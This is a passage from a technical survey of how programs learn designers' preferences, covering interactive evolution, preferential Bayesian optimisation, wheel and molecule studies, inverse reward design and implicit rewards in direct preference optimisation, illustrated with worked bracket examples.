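Finally, the model assumes that preferences form a consistent order. Suppose a designer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each three times out of four. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair, although she clearly favoured one option in each. Her preferences can form a cycle like this if she focuses on weight in one pair and appearance in the next. Ou and colleagues point out that programs commonly treat such reversals as noise without examining why the person changed her mind.

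### Breeding designs by eye

People guided searches by choosing among designs long before programs modelled their preferences. In interactive evolution, a person picks the parents of each generation in a genetic algorithm instead of leaving the choice to a score, as users of William Latham's Mutator did. Hideyuki Takagi surveyed the field in 2001, and later researchers treat interactive evolution as the forerunner of preference-based optimisation.

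Its main problem is fatigue. With a population of 20 over 50 generations, a person has to look at 1,000 designs, which is tiring even though it is a very small number for an evolutionary search. NASA's antenna algorithm evaluated millions. As people tire, they may choose carelessly or accept something mediocre to be finished. Gordana Novakovic turned to clay before she had started. The basic method also makes poor use of the designer's choices, because the program discards rejected designs and keeps no record of why similar ones might fail.

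Interactive evolution is still in use. *GEMS* (2026) gives chemists direct and continuous control over a genetic algorithm that designs molecules. Most other tools put the chemist's feedback into a scoring function, which then guides the search. Direct control lets the chemist correct the search as soon as she dislikes its direction, but she has to keep watching it.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

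Preferential Bayesian optimisation is meant to learn more from each answer. It keeps a probabilistic model of the designer's taste, uses it to pick the next pair of designs to compare, and updates it after each choice.

This invented example uses a plain, a curved and an ornate bracket. The program starts with three possible tastes and gives each the same probability.

| | Likes plain | Likes curved | Likes ornate |
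|---|---|---|---|
| Value of plain, curved, ornate | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Before any question | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After she picks ornate over plain | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| After she picks curved over ornate | 13% | 53% | 34% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a buyer who likes plain brackets would pick ornate over plain 12 per cent of the time. For the other two tastes the figures are 50 and 88 per cent. When the buyer picks ornate, the program multiplies the probability of each taste by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, which gives the third row of the table.

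The program now chooses another pair. One rule, which Ou and colleagues use, is to pick the pair whose better member has the highest expected value. That value is 1.92 for curved and ornate, 1.67 for plain and ornate, and 1.41 for plain and curved, so the program asks about curved and ornate. The question is sensible because the buyer probably likes one of the two, and her answer helps to show which. She picks curved. If the program stopped here, it would recommend the curved bracket, with an expected value of 1.53, ahead of ornate at 1.22.

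A real program considers far more than three tastes. It usually starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, which expresses the assumption that similar designs have similar value. After each answer, it has an estimate of $u$ for every design and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. Another common rule favours designs for which the estimate plus a multiple of the uncertainty is high, so the program tries some designs because their estimates are high and others because their estimates are uncertain.

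The search needs a stopping point too. In Ou and colleagues' experiment, the first four rounds showed results spread evenly over the space. After that, people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds. Satisfaction is a reasonable reason to stop, but people can only judge the designs they have seen.

Twenty rounds of comparisons can cover only a little of a large design space. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods struggle once a design has more than a moderate number of adjustable features, because they search the whole space at once. The paper's local versions search near the best design so far, and did especially well on test problems with many dimensions. In general, though, a local search can miss a good design far from where it began.

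The person may also have no definite answer, or change her aims halfway. The standard method assumes that her taste is fixed, but Schön describes designers who revise their aims in response to what they see. Ou and colleagues let their 360 participants answer "I don't know". Participants who had to rank several results without ties chose that option more often than those who could call two results equal, which suggests that a forced choice sometimes records a preference the person doesn't have. The optimiser couldn't use ties or "I don't know", so it discarded them.

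Ou and colleagues recommend an interface where people place several results on a scale, with ties and gaps allowed. They write that it had the highest learned score in both tasks. Their table supports this for photographs, but for summaries the interface scored about the same as the other ranking interfaces and lower than plain pairwise comparisons. Learned scores also have no natural unit, so comparing them between interfaces is doubtful.

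*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the same idea well known in reinforcement learning. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose, for example, the better backflip. A program fitted a reward to their choices, and the robot learned to earn that reward. The approach later became a standard way to train language models. Unlike the bracket search, it uses the fitted reward to score a great many attempts that no person looks at.

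### The car wheel study

A person choosing between pictures of wheels can't tell which would hold up under load. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs*, Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) therefore had software check the physics first and used people's choices only to search among the wheels that passed.

Their program draws one spoke and repeats it around a hub. Nine numbers describe the spoke, including its curvature and thickness, and the values the team tried give 2,450,000 combinations. The software first discards spokes that miss the hub or rim, stick out beyond the rim, cross themselves or have a negative width. It then runs a finite element analysis on wheels with five to ten copies of each remaining spoke, under a uniform pressure on the rim. About one in 80 combinations pass, or 30,502 in total.

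The second check is weaker than it sounds, because the team set no minimum strength. A spoke passes if the simulator can compute its displacement and stress for every number of spokes. The team says that the load is simplified and that passing the check certifies nothing about a real wheel.

Next, the team trained neural networks to describe the surviving spokes with five numbers instead of nine. The networks learned from pictures of the spokes as well as the original settings, so wheels that look alike tend to get similar numbers. The team could also train one of the five numbers to follow stiffness, stress or weight, with a correlation of about 0.99. A designer who wants a wheel stiffer than the median can limit the search to the upper half of the stiffness number's range, without judging stiffness by eye.

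In each round, preferential Bayesian optimisation proposes four wheels and the user picks one. The team first replaced the user with a program that always picked the wheel closest to a target. It measured closeness by intersection over union, which is the area covered by both spoke silhouettes divided by the area covered by at least one. Two silhouettes of 100 pixels each that share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67. The team ran 20 rounds for each of 100 targets and repeated this ten times.

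The search in the five-number space got closer to the targets than the search over the original nine numbers, and it proposed more feasible wheels. When the team built a smaller space the same way but skipped the screening, the search did worse than with the original nine numbers, so having fewer numbers to adjust did not help by itself. In another simulation, limiting the range of the stiffness, stress or weight number brought the results closer to the target in both shape and the chosen property.

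Forty people then did the same task. Each looked for ten target wheels in the five-number space and the same ten in the original space, with 20 choices per target. Half started with the five-number space and half with the original. Results were better in the five-number space on both measures for nearly the whole search. For eight of the ten targets, the closest final design from any participant was also closer to the target in the five-number space than in the original space.

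Owaki and colleagues report p-values but no effect sizes. For a paired test like theirs, a reader can use the p-values to estimate the effect size, $d=t/\sqrt{n}$, where $t$ is the test statistic and $n$ is the number of participants. This effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the participants' gains.

| Measure after 20 choices | p | Approximate $d$ |
|---|---|---|
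| Closeness to the target | $7.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.9 |
| Share of feasible wheels | $3.8\times10^{-15}$ | 2.0 |
| Time per choice (5.47 s against 5.82 s) | 0.016 | 0.4 |

The first two effects are large by the usual standards, which means the gain was consistent across people, but they don't measure how much closer the wheels looked. The largest effect is the least surprising, because the networks had learned the five-number space from feasible wheels only. The targets also came from the screened set, which gave that space a further advantage.

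Nine participants produced the best final designs in one space, and seven different participants produced the best in the other. The team suggests that each space may suit different people, but two groups of these sizes chosen at random from the participants would have nobody in common about one time in seven.

The participants were matching a target, not looking for a wheel they liked, so the experiment shows that people's choices can steer this search well when they know what they are looking for. A buyer whose taste is still forming might answer less consistently. Owaki and colleagues mention an earlier study in which Bayesian optimisation helped novice designers reach better solutions but left them feeling less in control. They also warn that screening can hide unconventional designs worth considering, which is the usual risk of a hard constraint.

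### What chemists like in a molecule

Choung and colleagues collected another large set of comparisons from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They asked the chemists to imagine an early search for a drug and choose which of two molecules to follow up. The question was deliberately vague, to get quick, intuitive answers. The chemists made more than 5,000 choices over several months, and the researchers used them to train a model called MolSkill.

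Before the main study, they checked whether chemists had a shared taste to learn. Nine chemists judged the same 200 pairs, and then 14 chemists judged another 200. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. If both answers to each question were equally common, two chemists would have agreed on about 70 per cent of the pairs in the first round and 66 per cent in the second. Chemists agreed more with themselves than with each other. Each round repeated 20 pairs, and chemists matched their own earlier answers at a kappa of about 0.6, or roughly 80 per cent of the time on the same assumption.

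MolSkill is a neural network that gives each molecule a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict the choice between them, as in the Bradley–Terry model. After every 1,000 answers, the program picked the new pairs with the most uncertain predictions. Its predictions for pairs outside the training data improved from 0.6 with 1,000 answers to above 0.74 with 5,000, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were still improving when the data ran out.

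In the main study, the team gave each pair of molecules to only one chemist and treated all 35 chemists as a single judge. This covered more molecules for the same effort, but the model learned an average preference that may not match any individual chemist's. If half the chemists like a feature and half dislike it, the model learns that the feature doesn't matter.

The scores captured something that standard measures miss. None of the usual computed properties had a correlation above 0.4 with them, and the closest was QED, a common formula for how drug-like a molecule is. Noise alone can't explain the weak correlations, because the scores predicted the chemists' choices. MolSkill also distinguished approved drugs from molecules that a computer had listed by combining atoms, while QED largely failed to. Part of MolSkill's advantage came from the drugs being bigger. When the team compared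 only the smaller molecules from another drug-like set, QED did well too.

The most direct evidence is a handful of molecules that passed Novartis's written filters but got poor scores from MolSkill. The team found awkward combinations in them, such as a long flexible molecule with too many different features, and thought it would be difficult to write rules for these faults. However, they picked and judged the examples themselves, so this is an illustration more than a test. They also used MolSkill to guide a program that generates molecules, but had to stop before the scores became extreme, because otherwise odd and invalid molecules appeared.

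The chemists in the study chose the molecules they preferred, and nobody tested those choices in a laboratory. The study therefore doesn't show that the molecules chemists like make better medicines.

Other researchers have since reused the data. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* uses 1,000 of the pairs to test whether language models share chemists' preferences. *E-GuARD*, which aims to detect compounds that give misleading results in laboratory tests, uses MolSkill as a stand-in expert. It trains on generated examples that a chemist would probably find attractive, since those are hard to catch. Such reuse takes little effort, but it relies on quick answers to one vague question for tasks that the chemists never considered.

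Newer tools also try to collect more than a choice. *FRAGMENTA* (2025) notes that feedback from chemists is often as coarse as yes or no. It takes their vague comments on several molecules, clarifies them and changes the generator's objective to match. In *Feedback Descent* (2025), written explanations improved the final result on one molecule task by 1.74 units over choices alone. The score came from a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein, so the experiment supports the value of explanations but shows nothing about chemists' preferences. *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery* (2025) deals with explanations from the model rather than the chemist. Existing models give a score without a reason, which makes it hard to notice when they have learned a chemist's bias.

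### What judges can and cannot see

Experienced people can still choose wrongly when a question has a correct answer. *Pyrite* (2026) recruited five chemists with an average of more than ten years' experience in computer-aided drug discovery. They were given pairs of computed poses, which are ways a molecule might sit in a protein, and judged which was closer to the position found by X-ray crystallography. Their answers were no better than chance. The researchers had planned to use the chemists' written reasons to guide an automatic method.

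This doesn't discredit MolSkill, because a chemist can't be wrong about which molecule she prefers in the way she can be wrong about where an atom sits. But a program fits both kinds of answer with the same formula, and you can't tell from the fit whether people were reporting a taste or guessing a fact. For example, a buyer's choices between shelf brackets are good evidence of which one looks right in her room, but they're poor evidence of which one will sag.

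When a quality can be measured, a program can combine measurements with an expert's comparisons. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) treats the comparisons as noisy evidence about a quantity that an experiment could also measure. At each step, the program weighs the information it expects from a question against the cost of asking. Cheap comparisons reduce the number of experiments needed, but if comparisons are expensive or unreliable, the program relies on measurement alone. This works for sag, but finding out whether the buyer likes the curve of the bracket requires asking her.

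How a program presents designs also affects people's judgements. In the drone experiment by Xu and colleagues, 29 drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students each judged the same designs in every format. When choosing between two drones, the students picked the best one more often from numbers than from pictures, by 2.3 standard deviations. With eight or 16 drones, the gap was 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations. Adding pictures to the numbers reduced the students' accuracy by 0.6 standard deviations for two drones and 0.3 for the larger sets. The hobbyists' results were similar, although the effect of adding pictures was not statistically significant with 16 drones.

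In the two-drone problem, 155 participants chose the odd-looking drone when they saw only numbers. When they also saw its picture, 55 of them switched to the conventional one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these participants' first answers would put the odd drone infinitely far ahead, while one fitted to their second answers would give it a lead of ln(100/55), or 0.60. A preference model trained on such answers therefore depends partly on whether the screen shows pictures.

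Accuracy here depends on how Xu and colleagues defined the best drone. Their formula weights hover time, cost and two measures of lift equally, so lift counts for half. One of the briefs required steady flight in a crosswind, which the formula leaves out. Some participants rejected asymmetrical drones because they expected them to be harder to maintain or manufacture. One said that the drone with the best statistics probably wouldn't work in real life, a fair doubt since the designs were simulated. Another thought that a strange shape might have advantages.

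Xu and colleagues suggest showing designers numbers first and pictures afterwards. For a preference model, it seems more important to show people what the eventual user will see and care about. Pictures suit the look of a wheel, but for a bracket's edge, the program would learn more from a printed sample than from pictures or numbers.

### Preference pairs without people

Some methods with "preference" in their name use no human preferences. Hou (2025), in *De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning*, trains a molecule generator with the method introduced for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For language models, people usually choose the better of each pair of outputs. Hou's program instead scores the molecules it generates with chemistry software, then pairs high-scoring molecules from its memory with lower-scoring ones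 from the latest batch. Hou presents this as an advantage because human annotation is expensive.

This seems to work well for optimising a score. Training starts with pairs whose scores are far apart and moves to pairs whose scores are closer, so the generator learns coarse differences before fine ones. On a benchmark task based on the drug perindopril, the method scored 0.883, which Hou reports as 6 per cent better than competing models.

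The pairs add no information about what people want, however. A molecule $y_w$ counts as preferred to $y_l$ only because

$$R(y_w)>R(y_l).$$

Anyone who has $R$ can work out all of these preferences without asking anybody. The pairs contain less information than the score, since they leave out how far apart the two scores are. Any human wishes in the result come from whoever wrote the scoring function. Hou also describes earlier work on proteins in which the pairs came from laboratory measurements of stability. Those pairs do add information about proteins, but not about what anyone wants.

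The designer's score left out stability, so for chairs made with 12 units of material, it gave the unstable chair (6, 6, 0) a value of 4.90 and the balanced chair (4, 4, 4) a value of 4.00. A program that builds pairs from this score would label the unstable chair as preferred, and training on a million such pairs would repeat the omission. Under the true preference, the balanced chair scores 1.10 higher. If a person sat in both chairs and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, she would pick the balanced one about three times out of four.

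## Inferring preferences from specifications and existing designs

Asking people to compare designs takes time, and they can answer only about the designs they are shown. Other evidence of what they want already exists. A company that makes brackets has the specifications its engineers wrote, the products its customers kept buying and perhaps a generative model trained on those products. Nobody made these to record preferences, so a program that learns from them has to separate the influence of people's preferences from other influences.

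### Reading a specification in context

An optimiser normally treats its written score as the definition of a good design. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the score as evidence of what the designer wants. In its example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward leaves out, and drives into it. Alice had tested her reward where there was no lava, so the omission is not evidence that she would accept the robot crossing it.

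The method assumes that an author is likely to write a particular score if optimising it gives good results in the cases she has in mind. Let $\tilde R$ be the score she wrote, $M$ those cases, and $x$ a result of optimising $\tilde R$ in them. Then

$$P(\tilde R\mid U,M)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid\tilde R,M]\big).$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, because the optimiser may not return the same result every time. The number $\alpha$ measures how good she is at writing scores. If it is 0 she writes them at random, and if it is large she nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true preference:

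$$P(U\mid\tilde R,M)\propto P(\tilde R\mid U,M)\,P(U).$$

To turn the first expression into a probability, the program has to divide it by its sum over every reward Alice could have written, and each term in that sum needs its own optimisation. One of the paper's shortcuts is to act as if Alice, instead of writing a reward, had demonstrated the behaviour that reward produces in her test area $\alpha$ times. The value of $\alpha$ is higher when the program assumes Alice is better at writing rewards.

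### A bracket for the balcony

In this constructed example, a buyer wants shelf brackets for her living room. Plain steel brackets cost £4 and stainless steel ones £9. Both are strong enough, and neither will rust indoors. She tests a score based on price alone, which selects plain steel. She is happy with the result and makes this score her specification. A year later she uses it to order a bracket for her balcony, where plain steel will rust. Avoiding the rust may be worth £0, £2 or £10 to her, and the program initially treats these values as equally likely.

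| What avoiding rust is worth to her | £0 | £2 | £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of plain steel on the balcony | −4 | −6 | −14 |
| Value of stainless steel on the balcony | −9 | −9 | −9 |
| Probability after her indoor test | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Probability if she had tested on the balcony | 51% | 49% | under 1% |

The probabilities come from the formula, with $\alpha=1$ and two scores she could have written, price alone or price plus £10 for rust. Indoors both scores select plain steel, so her choice between them is no evidence of how much she minds rust. On the balcony they select different brackets, so if she had watched plain steel rust there and still scored brackets on price alone, she almost certainly would not pay £10 to avoid it.

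After the indoor test, the program has to choose without knowing her view. On average plain steel is worth −8 and stainless −9, so a program that maximised the average would send plain steel, which is a bad mistake if she minds rust a lot. Maximising the average is the same as replacing the three possible preferences with their mean, and it ignores how far apart they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead:

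$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\min_i\;U_i(x),$$

where the $U_i$ are preferences drawn from those that are still plausible. At worst plain steel is worth −14 and stainless −9, so this rule sends stainless.

Asking her would be better still. With her answer, the program would send plain steel in the first two cases and stainless in the third, for an average of −6.33. That is £1.67 better than its best average without asking, so the question is worthwhile if she values the time and annoyance of answering at less than that.

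Awkwardly, the cautious rule's answer depends on the baseline the program measures from, as the paper's appendix discusses. The figures in the table use buying nothing as the baseline. If the program instead scored each bracket relative to plain steel, plain steel would always get 0 and stainless would at worst get −5, so the same rule would send plain steel. In the robot experiments, the best baseline was the average result in the area where Alice had tested, which made the robot fall back on familiar behaviour when it was unsure.

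### Tests with lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran these experiments on small grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that optimised the reward as written entered the lava more often than robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot using worst-case planning headed for the square that both sensors classified as the target.

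In harder versions, the robot had no direct sign of lava, only 50 numbers for each square that followed a pattern set by the terrain. The method still worked when the reward was a formula fitted to those numbers. Every robot did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava as "target" before any inference began. A program that sorted brackets into a few categories before inferring anything could lose information in the same way.

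The researchers chose the rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the tests don't show how well the formula describes a working engineer. The formula treats an engineer's errors as random, although engineers trained in the same way may all forget the same thing. The program also needs a list of possible preferences that includes one close to the true preference. If the bracket software has no variable for rust or anything correlated with it, it can't represent uncertainty about how much the buyer minds rust.

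### Asking about scores

A specification mostly shows what its author thought was best in her tests, and little about how she would rank the other options. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the program's score until it buys the right ticket, a $7 non-stop flight, but forgets to include a penalty for overnight flights. The next time, it buys her a cheap overnight flight. The program could not have learned her view of overnight flights through inverse reward design, because the $7 flight was the best choice whether or not she minded flying at night.

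The paper's remedy is to offer her a few scores at a time, chosen so that her answer is likely to be informative. For example, two scores that both ignore stops might lead to a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. If she picks the second score, the program learns that she would pay at least $2 to sleep in her own bed. In tests where simulated users gave all the answers, larger sets were more informative at first, but smaller ones overtook the original method after as few as five questions.

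These questions would not help the buyer with the balcony if the program asked them in her living room. No bracket there has any rust, so she would be comparing rust-free brackets whichever scores the program offered. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to reduce it by choosing the test setting as well as the questions. For example, someone could show her a bracket that has spent a winter outside.

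### What people have made and kept

A program can also learn preferences that nobody wrote down. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. Without being asked, she takes care not to knock it over, because whoever built it must have gone to a lot of trouble.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. In one example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for a while, and the vase is still intact. Someone who didn't care about the vase might well have walked through it, so Alice probably does care.

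The algorithm considers each history $h$ that could have produced the present state $s$, and looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make this state most likely:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_h P(h,s\mid\theta).$$

The method assumes that Alice usually acts in her own interest but chooses more randomly when little is at stake. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward she specified. Shah and colleagues compared this method with simpler ones, including one that penalises any change to the room.

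| Situation | Penalise any change | Infer from the present state |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the way | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train is running round a track | Breaks the train, which stops it moving | Leaves it running |
| Two apples are in a basket, and there are no instructions | Does nothing | Picks more apples |
| The train needs a battery that nobody mentioned | Lets it run down | Puts in a new one |
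| A vase stands far from Alice's route | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The last row shows when an intact vase is poor evidence that Alice cared about it. The algorithm was given her starting point, and no sensible route from there went near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared. When the researchers did not specify her starting point, the algorithm also included routes on which she could have broken the vase, and the robot went around it.

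The longer a vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that Alice was being careful. Two apples in the basket after a hundred steps suggest that she isn't very interested in apples, since she could have picked many more.

These experiments used tiny grid worlds, and the researchers call some of their assumptions unrealistic. They told the algorithm how the world responds to every action and which features might matter. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and Abbeel, 2021) describes a program that learned both for itself. After observing a single moment of someone performing a skill well, it reproduced that skill in a physics simulator.

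### What a catalogue shows

The same reasoning applies to brackets that people have designed and sold. Suppose that one in ten brackets designed without considering screws would happen to leave room for a screwdriver. If 20 manufacturers working independently all leave room, the probability that they would all do so by chance is one in $10^{20}$. Somebody plainly wants that room, and a program could infer the requirement although no specification mentions it. But if 19 of the manufacturers copied the other one, the probability rises to one in ten.

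A feature can also survive for reasons unrelated to what the buyer likes. All 20 brackets may be grey because grey plastic is cheap. Somebody may have kept an ugly bracket for years because removing it would leave four holes in the wall. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues made similar mistakes. It gave carpets a small positive value because Alice's likely routes crossed them. It also inferred that she didn't want batteries, because one was gone and a dislike of batteries explained that almost as well as a wish to keep the train running.

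Some preferences are satisfied without any effort. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air, but their algorithm would not infer this preference because the air contains oxygen regardless of what people do. Similarly, no bracket on the market is radioactive, but designers never had to work to make sure of that.

The inferred reward usually favours leaving things roughly as they are, whereas most specifications require some change. Adding the two rewards together means choosing how heavily to weight one against the other, and a poor choice produces a robot that breaks things or one that doesn't move. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

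### Generative models and the reference distribution

A generative model trained on a catalogue of brackets learns which shapes are common. Its reference distribution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, gives the probability that it produces design $x$ before anyone optimises the model for a score. If nearly every bracket in the catalogue has unobstructed screw holes, so will nearly every bracket the model generates. The model therefore reproduces requirements that nobody wrote down, but it also reproduces incidental features, such as grey plastic.

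To raise the score without losing all of this, engineers often look for a new distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

*DDO-RM* (2026) gives this as the standard objective for language models trained on human preferences. The KL term is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as $\pi$ shifts towards designs that the original model seldom produced. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that shift.

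The best $\pi$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

To see why, solve the first equation for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice.

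With three brackets and some invented numbers, the result looks like this:

| | Plain | Curved | Ornate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, $R$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Original probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| New probability, $\beta=1$ | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| New probability, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, $\beta=1$ | −0.56 | 0.44 | 1.44 |

The ornate bracket has the best score, but at $\beta=1$ the model still produces it least often, because it was rare to begin with. Halving $\beta$ makes it the most common.

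The last row runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the table it is 0.56 below $R$ for every bracket, so the differences between brackets match those in $R$ exactly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the missing constant cancels when comparing any two outputs for the same request.

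Direct preference optimisation uses this cancellation. It puts the implicit rewards of a chosen and a rejected output into the Bradley–Terry formula, then adjusts the generator until the chosen outputs tend to have higher implicit rewards than the rejected ones. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method still involves a reward model, because the ratio of probabilities acts as one.

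The same ratio can help someone examine a generator that somebody else has retrained. If retraining made a bracket with rounded edges eight times as likely, the bracket's implicit reward is $\beta\ln 8$, or about $2.1\beta$. This reward shows what the training favoured, which may differ from what the people who ran it intended.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

The formula recovers $R$ exactly only if training finds the optimum. A real generator learns from a limited set of pairs, and its implicit reward may be wrong about designs outside that set. The closest tests so far compare language models, and in them training a separate reward model has mostly worked better.

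Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, using the same data and loss function. The explicit models scored an answer from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit ones used the probability of the answer's words. After training both kinds on general chat, the researchers tested how often each identified which of two answers people or graders had preferred. Guessing would score 0.5.

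| Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| The same answers, reworded or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

A smaller experiment showed the weakness with rewording clearly. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model got the original answers right. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. Training that makes one phrase more likely can make another phrase with the same meaning less likely.

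An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. In one experiment, implicit models trained to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start identified 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, but couldn't produce a single correct route. This rules out the explanation that an implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to do both.

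*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) found a similar gap when the right answer depended on the user's taste. It gave reward models a request, such as one for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, and several answers in different styles, only one of which suited the request. Of two reward models built on the same language model, the explicit one chose correctly in 62.7 per cent of pairs and the implicit one in 55.4 per cent. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so the figures might differ for real users.

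Implicit rewards can also be wrong for outputs that appear in the training data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and a generator with only one adjustable parameter. This generator can't represent every ranking, so training produces a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If one pair dominates, the trained model can reverse a preference and earn a lower reward than before training. A design team that collected most of its comparisons on one pair of brackets might therefore make its generator worse, even if every answer was honest.

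None of these tests involved physical designs, and the result for mathematics and code shows that the implicit reward sometimes does better. Paraphrases could still cause trouble for generators that write designs as text. Chemists' usual text notation, for example, allows several strings for one molecule, and a preference for the molecule should apply to all of them.

### Many explanations for one choice

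A person who always buys the lightest bracket may value lightness a little or a great deal. She may also care about rust but never have encountered it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour and described the general problem, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. More examples of the same behaviour don't help to tell these functions apart.

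Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the program does next. Joar Skalse and several co-authors work this out for different kinds of evidence in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same design, the program can use any of them. This is true in the buyer's living room, where all three attitudes to rust favour plain steel. The ambiguity causes problems when the program applies the reward somewhere new, and observing people in more varied situations is usually the best way to reduce it.

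A harder problem is that people make mistakes. Someone who buys an ugly bracket may like it, or may have wanted a handsome one and chosen badly. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations. Any behaviour that fits a person who pursues a goal perfectly also fits one who has the opposite goal and always does the reverse of what would achieve it. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd explanations can be about as simple as the sensible one.

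Researchers usually accept the proof and add assumptions about how people behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people write scores that work in their own tests, and under the Bradley–Terry model, people more often choose what they prefer. It is implausible, for example, that the buyer hates every bracket she has chosen. Researchers can also study people's mistakes in tasks where the goal is known. They might pay people to find the lightest safe bracket, notice that many overlook options at the bottom of the screen, and allow for the same habit when those people shop for themselves. This still assumes that the habit carries over, but that is much weaker than assuming people choose perfectly.

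Inferring preferences is also difficult because people care about things that they infer and may never observe, as John Wentworth argues in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*. A parent wants the bracket above a child's bed to be free of hidden cracks, but she reacts to what she can see. A program that learns from her reactions may therefore learn that she likes brackets that look solid, and optimising for that could give her a thick, solid-looking bracket with a crack inside. To give her what she wants, the program needs something in its own model of the bracket that corresponds to her idea of a crack.

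Engineers can already check for cracks. They can X-ray the bracket, load it until it breaks and tell the buyer the result. Wentworth has argued that some concepts are natural enough for quite different minds to arrive at them, which would make a buyer's concepts easier to match. Matching is harder when the buyer understands a quality in her own way. Someone who wants a shelf with good feng shui cares about something real to her, but finite element analysis can't compute it, and the program might instead optimise for whatever her past choices had in common.

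### Precedent and novelty

Learning from past designs makes new ones harder to reach. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows by how much. Let A be a familiar bracket and B an unusual one. Then

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\;e^{(R(B)-R(A))/\beta}.$$

If B had one-millionth of A's original probability, the two become equally likely only when

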